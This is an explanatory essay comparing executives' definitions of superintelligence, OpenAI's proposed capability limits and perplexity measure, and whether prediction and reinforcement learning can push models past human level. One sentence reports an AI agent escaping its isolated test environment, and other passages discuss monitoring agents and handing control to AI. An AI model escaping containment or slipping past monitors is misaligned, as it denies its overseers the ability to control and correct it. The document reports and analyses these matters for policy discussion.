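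Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, has used two thresholds. In June 2025 he defined digital superintelligence as smarter than any human at anything. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted AI smarter than any individual by the end of that year or the next, and AI smarter than all of humanity collectively by about 2030 or 2031. A system could cross the first threshold and still be far from the second, since no individual can do what a research field or an industry does. Musk has also begun to use "SI" loosely. On the same day as Wang's post, he wrote that a SpaceX landing had not used AI, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future", which sounds more like a new name for AI than a forecast of a superhuman mind.

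### The definitions side by side

Only Hassabis proposed a test of his own. The other entries in the table's last column are inferences from what each executive said.

| Executive | Human standard | Breadth | Autonomy | Must it keep learning? | What would show the bar was met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2026 | Best executives and scientists | Company leadership and research | High, to run a company | Not stated | It runs a major company better than any executive and does better research than top scientists |
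| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | "Human capacity" | Whatever its user wants | Works alone on goals the user sets | Implied, since it must know its user | It makes inventions that people could not |
| Suleyman, November 2025 | Specialists in a field | Mostly one domain at a time | Deliberately limited | Not stated | It beats specialists, for example at diagnosis, and stays under control |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Days or weeks of work alone | Not stated | It does prize-level work in many fields |
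| Hassabis, February 2026 (for AGI) | The full range of human minds, including Einstein's | All cognitive abilities | Not stated | Yes | It finds general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A very able young learner | Every job, after learning it | Enough to hold a job | Yes, above all | It masters unfamiliar jobs, and its copies pool what they learn |
| Wang, November 2026 | All humans, by a factor of 1,000 | Every field | Possibly beyond human control | Not stated | Nothing, without a unit |
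| Musk, June 2025 | Any individual | Everything | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody can beat it at any mental task |

A system that proves famous theorems but cannot run a company unaided clearly fails Musk's definition and falls short of Wang's description, because people are better at running a company. It also fails Altman's definition, however good its research. Hassabis would not call it AGI, since it lacks some human abilities. Proving a conjecture that somebody else has stated is also different from inventing a theory like general relativity. AI systems were close to this description at the end of 2026. Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but in Hong's trial no model met the standard Epoch AI applies to its own employees.

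A system that outdoes every mathematician but can't run a company would most easily satisfy Suleyman's definition. If it stays within its limits, it is roughly what he wants to build, and he might count its inability to run a company as an advantage. It could also satisfy Zuckerberg's definition if a new theorem counts as an invention and ordinary users can direct the system. Amodei names unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI can do and doesn't mention companies, so the system would meet his definition only if it were equally good in most other fields and could work alone for weeks. For Sutskever, failing to run a company today wouldn't disqualify the system, since a gifted teenager would fail too. It would have to be able to become a good chief executive after some time in junior posts, and proving theorems doesn't show whether it could.

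### A proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human empowerment and control over the future as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They think every leading company should make the same commitment.

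*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the two principles of OpenAI's proposal. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI argues that companies must follow the same rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. When an agent escaped its isolated test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

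As Constantin points out, the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is about right as the text stands, because a limit with no starting value does not constrain any company. The second principle would have some force if the companies agreed on the thresholds, because whoever wanted to go further would then bear the burden of proof. Altman and Brockman may not agree on how heavy that burden should be. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that both consider handing control to AI a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards.

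OpenAI had already suggested in its 2023 post that companies might agree to cap how much AI capability grows each year. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports hearing several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, say in October that the world may want to limit how intelligent future systems become. Newton objected that no single company or country can enforce such a limit, and that the US government opposed it.

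Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress instead of its level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow down so that safety work can catch up. In principle, a speed limit needs a measure of capability just as much as a cap does, and nobody can yet measure intelligence in units. In practice, companies can approximate a speed limit with delays of a fixed length, which anyone with access to their records can check. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, well short of the 60 days Amodei had earlier called for, and that it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

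### Why perplexity is an awkward measure

OpenAI does have a measure in mind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his argument is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, while the later methods mainly harness it. The measure follows directly from the loss used in pretraining:

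perplexity = e^(total loss ÷ number of tokens)

In the echidna example, the four losses added up to 9.27, an average of 2.32 per token, so the perplexity is e^2.32, or about 10. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity has one advantage over the usual alternative, the amount of computation used in training. If a company trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the model falls below a limit on computation, but a limit on perplexity still applies to it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also finds it useful but sees two obvious problems.

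First, perplexity measures only pretraining. The scores OpenAI published for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, differ little. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because OpenAI had since used reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason at length. A limit set just past GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Perplexity also doesn't account for how many copies of a model a company runs or how long each one thinks. The scores improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the measure may be more informative about recent models than about those of 2023 to 2025.

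The other problem is that these scores are hard to compare between companies. Suppose a rival's model gives the echidna passage the same overall probability, but its software cuts the passage into two tokens instead of four. The average loss doubles to 4.64 and the perplexity rises from 10 to 103, although the two models predict the text equally well. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would still need a shared test text that none of their models had seen in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

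Even a perfectly comparable score would not give a limit "relative to people", because people are bad at this task. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, so on this measure AI passed people years ago, when nobody was worried about losing control of it. A score also does not show which abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of attempts to build superintelligence, remarked about the published graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

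The moving human standard is also a problem here, because Altman and Brockman want the limits to rise as people become more capable. If the standard is a person using the latest AI, each new model helps raise the limit meant to restrain the next one. Using an unaided person as the standard avoids this, but ignores the tools that overseers have.

Monitorability, OpenAI's suggested basis for the first threshold, may be a better starting point than perplexity because it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Testers could, for example, plant a hundred harmful actions in the records of an agent's work and count how many the monitors catch. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion, argues that AI improving itself in a closed loop, without people, is a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or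 computing thresholds. An inspector wouldn't need to measure the intelligence of a company's models to check whether people still make the main decisions in its research.

In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's post excellent but says that rejecting a handover to AI "is not a plan". He expects strong pressure to let a superintelligence make the decisions once one exists, and he thinks every known alternative looks worse in some way.

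### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, two months before OpenAI's proposal, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changed the name but not the legal definition of AI. The government's term therefore covers all AI, including spam filters, whereas the usual meaning, according to Rediff (2025), is machines more intelligent than the smartest humans.

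Newton treats the order as a branding exercise that distracted from the question of where AI is heading. It also means that people now have to work out which meaning of "superintelligence" a document uses. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on the same day, concerns AI in general. Altman presented the perplexity proposal as a way to further the accord's goals, but he was writing about systems that don't exist yet. Members of Congress have also introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If the word had the executive order's meaning, the act's title would describe a ban on AI in general, including spam filters.

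OpenAI has relied on a sharp distinction between current AI and superintelligence. Its November 2025 post, *AI progress and recommendations*, says that most developers working at around today's capability levels should face minimal new regulation, and it discusses superintelligence as a separate scenario. The company's 2023 post made a similar distinction. The threshold for superintelligence therefore affects which products need special oversight, and a vague definition leaves developers a good deal of room to say that they haven't reached it.

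### Is the word marketing?

Critics often suspect that superintelligence is a sales term. Meta, Microsoft and Sutskever's company have all used it in the name of a team or firm. Anyone who warns that their product may soon outthink everyone is also claiming that it is extraordinarily good. Landymore compares Altman's warning about the pace of AI to a satirical newspaper headline, because Altman runs one of the companies that set that pace.

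Brock makes a more careful version of the charge, about AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, AGI reportedly counted as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that a company could earn that much from a product nobody would call a mind, and that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. He argues that defining intelligence by what sells benefits the sellers, because nobody then has to say what intelligence is. Altman's phrase "early versions" of superintelligence is convenient in the same way, since no observation would show that they had failed to arrive.

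Defenders can answer that superintelligence is more than a slogan for customers, because the companies' plans and spending match their words. In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meta paid about $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, the data company Wang ran, and hired him to lead its superintelligence work. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in 2025 although it had no product to advertise.

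The spending shows that executives and investors expect much more capable AI to be valuable. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a company that expected only very good office automation would buy many of the same chips. Choices that put a company at a disadvantage and bring in no customers are better evidence. OpenAI published its perplexity scores although competitors could use them to judge its progress, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training. These choices suggest real concern about the next models, but Anthropic's stated reasons were the security of its model's parameters and the quality of its alignment, which would justify a delay for any system that was good at hacking. A company could both believe in superintelligence and enjoy the publicity. To make its claims about superintelligence testable, it would have to say in advance what its system must do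 and what result would count as failure, as Hassabis did for AGI.

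## What predicting human text can and cannot teach

By almost any definition, a superintelligence has to outperform people, yet every leading language model starts by learning to predict what people have written. Many sceptics conclude that such a model can at best equal the people who wrote its training text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of human writing, so a perfectly pretrained model would write just as people do, mistakes included. On this view, more parameters and more text would bring the model closer to human level but never above it.

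This correctly describes the target of pretraining. Whether that target also limits what a model can do depends on what the model must learn to get close to it and on how people use the model's predictions.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Sutskever gave a counterexample in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the day after GPT-4 was released. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. To predict that name, a reader has to work back from the clues to the crime, whereas the author can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards.

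Williamson makes a similar point by hiding one symbol in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook and asking the reader to supply it. Any mathematician can tell that the symbol probably stands for a point, but only someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point. Williamson uses the example to argue against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them. He concludes that a system that predicts very well must have some sort of understanding. That understanding could still be limited to what humans know, because Hartshorne knew which point he meant, and a model could fill every such gap without knowing more geometry than he did.

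Predicting a text requires knowing more than its author knew only when something other than the author determines what comes next. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a blog post that credits the idea to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the hypothetical example of doctors who write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor only has to write this down. A model would need something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably from the earlier notes.

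*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives several more examples. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its primes. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but a model that has just read 8,633 has to factor it to predict what comes next. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the scientists may have been unable to predict. Even ordinary prose may have taken its author hours to revise, while the model gets one pass through its layers for each token.

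Yudkowsky also distinguishes between making an error and predicting one. An actress who can predict a man's mistakes can play him convincingly without being as error-prone as he is. Similarly, a base model that writes like a mediocre student may know more than one. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested using this ability by asking a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. The model might extrapolate the answer from ordinary people's data, even if no such person exists. But the training data contains nothing written by this person, so training has never favoured a wise answer over one that merely sounds wise.

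Yudkowsky calls it a mathematical truth that models train on a harder task than being human. Some readers objected to this step in the comments, and they have a point, because the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence of how well a particular system will do it. Brains arguably face an equally open-ended task. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On that theory, people also learn from a task nobody can do perfectly, and they reach only human-level intelligence. The examples therefore remove one reason to expect models to stop at the human level, but they don't show that any model will surpass it.

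Learning a rarely needed ability also lowers the average loss very little. Suppose one token in a million depends on an inference no person could make, and a model learns to make it, raising the probability of those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on each of them falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only about two millionths. Slightly better guesses about commas could easily lower the average loss more.

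### Better than readers, mostly through memory

Language models already predict the next word much better than people do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews the evidence from reading speed. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists have used language models to estimate how predictable each word in a text is. In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. From around 2022 this relationship reversed, because newer models predicted many words far better than human readers did.

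Oh and Linzen attribute this to models' better long-term and short-term memory. A reader can finish "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo" only if they have learned the fact and remember it. A typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also forget much less of what they have read. In the short term, a transformer keeps every earlier word of a long text available, so when a passage repeats, it can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People who read the same passage twice predict it much less accurately.

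Human readers and language models show a related difference on sentences such as "The old man the boat". Most readers take "the old man" as a unit and stumble at the second "the" before they realise that "man" is the verb. Models have only mild difficulty, quite possibly because they can keep both readings open at once.

So the sceptics' claim is false if it means that a model cannot beat the people who wrote its training text at anything. But these advantages come mostly from reading and retaining far more text than a person could. They make it plausible that a model can know more than any one person, but are much weaker evidence that it can think better.

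### How a model can beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether a model trained only to imitate people can beat them at their own goal, in this case winning at chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The models received the moves and results as plain text, without the ratings, board or rules. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

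The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, roughly that of an ordinary amateur. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how the software picks a move from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1 it picks at random in proportion to them. Near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model cannot beat its best teacher at temperature 1. Suppose that k teachers contribute equally to every position, and that fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that teacher i plays move y in position x. The model with the lowest loss is then the average of the teachers:

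f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If R is the average reward, such as the chance that a move is right, the model's reward is the average of the teachers' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

In this setting the sceptics are right, and even slightly overestimate the model, which only equals the average teacher. Picking the most likely move changes the result because the model then takes a vote among the teachers instead of averaging them. In the following made-up example, three teachers face four equally common types of position.

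| Position | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Teacher 3 | Model samples a move | Model picks the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Right | Right | Right 67% of the time | Right |
| B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right 67% of the time | Right |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | Right 67% of the time | Right |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Never right | Wrong |

On positions A to C, each teacher is right two thirds of the time, and so is a model that samples its moves. A model that always picks the likeliest move is right every time. In position D, all three teachers play the same wrong move, so the model plays it too, at any temperature. Over all four types of position, each teacher scores 50%, and the model that picks the likeliest move scores 75%, with all its errors in position D.

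The vote scores perfectly on A to C only because the teachers' errors never overlap. If the three teachers made mistakes independently, and any two who were wrong at the same time chose the same wrong move, the vote would be right only 74% of the time. With 101 such teachers, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A model trained on the internet learns from millions of people, so scattered errors mostly cancel out and shared errors matter most.

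Voting also fits the details of the chess results. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model limited to 1500 failed because its teachers' moves varied less. They did find less variety, though they could measure it only in positions that occurred many times. They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise.

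*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study from largely the same group, covers two more ways a model can outperform its teachers. In the study, simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places, so that no model could know the facts in advance. Voting worked well here too. When each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts, the model got over 80% right, because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.

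When most people share a misconception and only a few specialists know better, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, but a model can still do well if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's, or 60% overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from that text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. It beats both of them even at temperature 1, because the one who knows a subject better writes more of the text about it. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but models still came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

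The hardest case requires a model to combine facts that no single expert knows together. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, and the model must say where the company's founder was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. Writing out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. A model that combined everything known by the people who wrote its training text could still be very useful, and better than any individual across many fields. It would satisfy some of the weaker definitions of superintelligence even if it produced only ideas that at least one of those people could have had.

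### The ideal predictor

A theoretical argument suggests that prediction could achieve much more. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict any sequence, now called Solomonoff induction. It is the predicting half of AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could be producing the data and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). It discards the programs that conflict with the data so far and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

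Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. One program, 5 bits long, repeats 01 forever. Another, 9 bits long, prints 010101 and then only ones. Both fit, but the shorter one has sixteen times the weight, so if these were the only candidates, the next digit would be 0 with probability 16/17, or 94%. If a 0 does appear, the longer program drops out. (Real programs are usually longer, and the ideal predictor considers infinitely many of them.)

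The method works well on any computable source, because the true source is always among the candidates. If the source has a program of K bits, the mixture gives every text at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the source itself gives it. Taking logarithms yields

loss of the ideal predictor ≤ loss of the true source + K · ln 2

however long the text is. If a program of a million bits could describe how people produce text, the ideal predictor would lose at most 693,000 more than the true source in total. Over a trillion tokens that is less than one millionth per token.

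No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining is a limited approximation of it that improves with scale. A network cannot try every program on every text, but it can do much of the search once, during training, and store the results in its parameters. Text from very different sources, such as recipes, proofs and computer code, trains it to identify quickly what kind of process is producing a given text. The training loss also measures how far a model could compress the text, and good compression requires finding the regularities behind it.

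The argument does not show that a network of realistic size can represent the best predictions, or that gradient descent will find them. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) addresses one form of this doubt, that transformers can only interpolate between their training examples. It uses the XOR rule, under which two inputs give 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Changing either input reverses the answer, so the most similar examples are misleading because they have the opposite answer. Several standard methods that rely on similarity got every held-out case wrong, while a two-layer transformer learned the rule. So the architecture can go beyond interpolation, at least in a small case built for the purpose, but this result does not show how often it does so on ordinary text.

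Real models also learn far less efficiently from data than the ideal predictor, which on average makes the fewest possible mistakes while it learns. The gap is still large, as Llama 3 was trained on 150,000 childhoods' worth of words. In 2023 Sutskever was confident that models could surpass people by learning to predict text, but he told Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Part of the gap may arise because developers want models to absorb so much knowledge. Oh and Linzen report that models trained on 100 million words or fewer can learn robust generalisations about language.

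Even the ideal predictor only predicts what people will write, whether or not it is true. If every author of a body of text believed that the Sun circles the Earth, it would predict that the next author will say so too. It might also have inferred from their astronomical tables that they are wrong, but someone would have to find a way to elicit that conclusion. The predictor also does not choose actions, so AIXI adds planning to it. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far today's agents and reinforcement learning provide equivalent planning.

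### What human records leave out

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is nearing the limit of what it can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. No existing text contains the theorems and inventions that people have yet to discover. They propose that AI learn mainly from its own experience.

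The detective novel suggests a partial answer, since a text can contain every clue to something that nobody has written down. But a detective can go and check, while a model that learns only by prediction can't test a conclusion that the text leaves open. This objection is mainly about pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model exactly such tests, but only where a program can compute the reward, so the objection still applies to later models in fields such as history and much of law. The AI proofs of 2026 don't refute Silver and Sutton either, since the models behind them had gone through a great deal of training after pretraining. (The abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that models trained mainly on human writing cannot form basic concepts that people lack, is a stronger claim.)

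Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that text contains too little information about the physical world. He argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, which lets it predict the consequences of its actions and plan accordingly, and that language models don't acquire an adequate one. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives some 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That adds up to about 10^15 bytes, around fifty times the training data of the largest language models at the time.

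The comparison is rough, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and a byte of text usually carries far more information than a byte of video. Text also teaches more about the world than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found that the chess models' internal states reflected which side was winning, even though the models were never shown a board. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes an older Llama model that, when asked, said each half of a cube cut in two has three faces. Newer models answer correctly.

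LeCun's objection still applies to models trained further on code and proofs, because that training gives them no experience of how tissue tears or how a patient leans before a fall. This matters a good deal for surgery and nursing, but much less for work that consists of reading and writing. LeCun objects to text more than to prediction, since his own alternative also learns by predicting. It predicts abstract features of what happens next in a video instead of the next word.

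He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and practically zero for the tens of thousands of tokens that leading models now average on a task, yet these models often succeed. The formula assumes that mistakes cannot be corrected, which is fairly realistic for a base model that continues from its own errors. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for noticing and correcting its mistakes, so this objection applies mostly to pretraining.

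### Learning to act from other people's actions

Genewein and colleagues note that records of what other people did can also be insufficient for learning to make decisions, however many there are, because the records often omit the reasons. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with a sore throat have a bacterial infection. Their doctor runs a quick test, doesn't write it down, and prescribes antibiotics to exactly those 30. In the records, everyone who got antibiotics turned out to have a bacterial infection.

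A model trained on these records learns to prescribe antibiotics to 30 of every 100 patients, and to predict an infection whenever the notes mention a prescription. Without the test result, it picks the 30 at random. It then treats its own prescriptions as evidence and predicts an infection in each of these patients with near certainty, although only about 9 of the 30 have one. More records from the same doctor would make the model more confident but no more accurate. Adding the missing test results would help, as would letting the model prescribe and observe what happens.

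This problem arises in both pretraining and instruction tuning, because both train the model to copy examples. Reinforcement learning can correct it, because the model's reward then depends on the consequences of its own actions. The correction is most reliable in situations similar to those the model has practised. Few hospitals would let a model learn by prescribing at random, so the problem could persist in medicine long after it has disappeared from programming.

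Writing also records ignorance poorly. People who don't know the answer to a question on a web forum usually don't reply, so the text contains far more answers than admissions of not knowing. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models invent facts partly because text doesn't label how uncertain its statements are. Further training has reduced the problem, but GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses frequently.

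### The shrinking supply of text

Even if prediction has no ceiling in principle, models need text to learn from. Training datasets have been growing faster than people write new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that there was still a lot left but that it would run out at some point. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thought the period of progress mainly through scale, which he dated from 2020 to 2025, was ending.

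The scaling law's term for limited text, B·D^(−β), shows how a shortage of text would limit improvement. If β is 0.3, doubling the amount of text, D, reduces this term by about 19%, and halving the term takes ten times as much text. Once D stops growing, the term stays constant, and a larger model can reduce only the term for limited model size.

Developers can add images, audio and video, or have models write new training text. Training repeatedly on unselected output from earlier models makes a model stop improving or get worse, partly because rare facts and unusual phrasings drop out with each round. Developers get better results by spending extra computation on each text, for example by generating many attempts and keeping only those that pass a check. The check adds information that the original model didn't have.

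The shortage of new human text limits pretraining directly. It also affects models trained further, because they start from a base model and further training can reinforce only what that model at least occasionally produces. But the later stages depend more on suitable tasks than on new human text, and a program can generate many of those tasks. Pretraining has also kept improving so far despite the shortage, as the recent gains in OpenAI's perplexity scores show.

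## Learning from results instead of from human examples

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell good results from bad ones, which is often much easier to get than examples of right answers. Someone who plays Go badly can still count the score at the end of a game and see who won. A program that learns from wins and losses can therefore become better than anyone who might have taught it, as has already happened in board games. It is less clear how much the method can improve language models, because a model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward.

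### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

The original AlphaGo astonished professionals with its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. It had begun by learning to predict human experts' moves. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and at first played at random. It improved by repeating a loop, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes roughly as follows.

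1. A neural network looks at the position and proposes moves. It gives each move a probability, p, and estimates who will win with a number v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
2. A search tries the proposals out. It explores 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds and turns the results into better move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays a move according to π and continues until the game ends. Training then shifts the network's p towards π and its v towards the actual result, z.

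The second step makes the improvement possible. At each point in a continuation, the search picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves the network considers most probable, but their bonus shrinks with every try, and moves that keep leading to good positions are tried more often.

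Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search finds that A loses a group of stones eight moves later, so it visits A 400 times and B 1,120 times. The improved probabilities are then 25% for A and 70% for B. Training raises the network's probability for B, and the next time a similar position comes up, the search can start from B and look further ahead. The full loss is

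loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term penalises wrong estimates of the winner, and the last keeps the parameters small. The middle term has the same form as the loss in pretraining, except that the target is the search's choice instead of a human's. A network that imitates people has nothing left to learn once it matches them. AlphaGo Zero's target improved whenever the network did, because a better network made the search stronger.

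After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had learned partly from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred some that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

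Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. So predicting expert moves and playing well are different skills, at least in Go.

The search remained important after training. On the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games, the final system scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move the network ranked highest without searching.

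Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate it perfectly, and the program finished about 19 games a second. Every game has a winner, and because the program always played an opponent of its own strength, it kept getting both wins and losses to learn from. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials, but language is much less structured.

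### Checking a language model's answers

With a language model, the simplest version of the method drops the search and keeps the idea of learning from results. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The objective is to maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y from p_θ(· | x)

Here D is a collection of tasks, x is one of them, y is an answer the model writes, and θ is the model's parameters. The reward r is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, so J is the share of answers that pass. The formula does not refer to how a person would have answered.

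The most common way to increase J is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same question. Each answer i gets a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three of sixteen programs pass their tests, the mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation 0.39. Each program that passed gets an advantage of about +2.08, and each that failed about −0.48. Training raises the probability of every token in the programs that passed and lowers it in those that failed. Success on a hard question therefore counts for more than success on an easy one. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the key step. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of the method's two basic limits. The other is that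 the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that such simple rewards could train a model to reason well. Its experimental model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, the rewards came from fixed rules that checked the format and either compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for the model it released, the company first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. Human examples were still useful, but more for making the reasoning readable than for making it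 correct.

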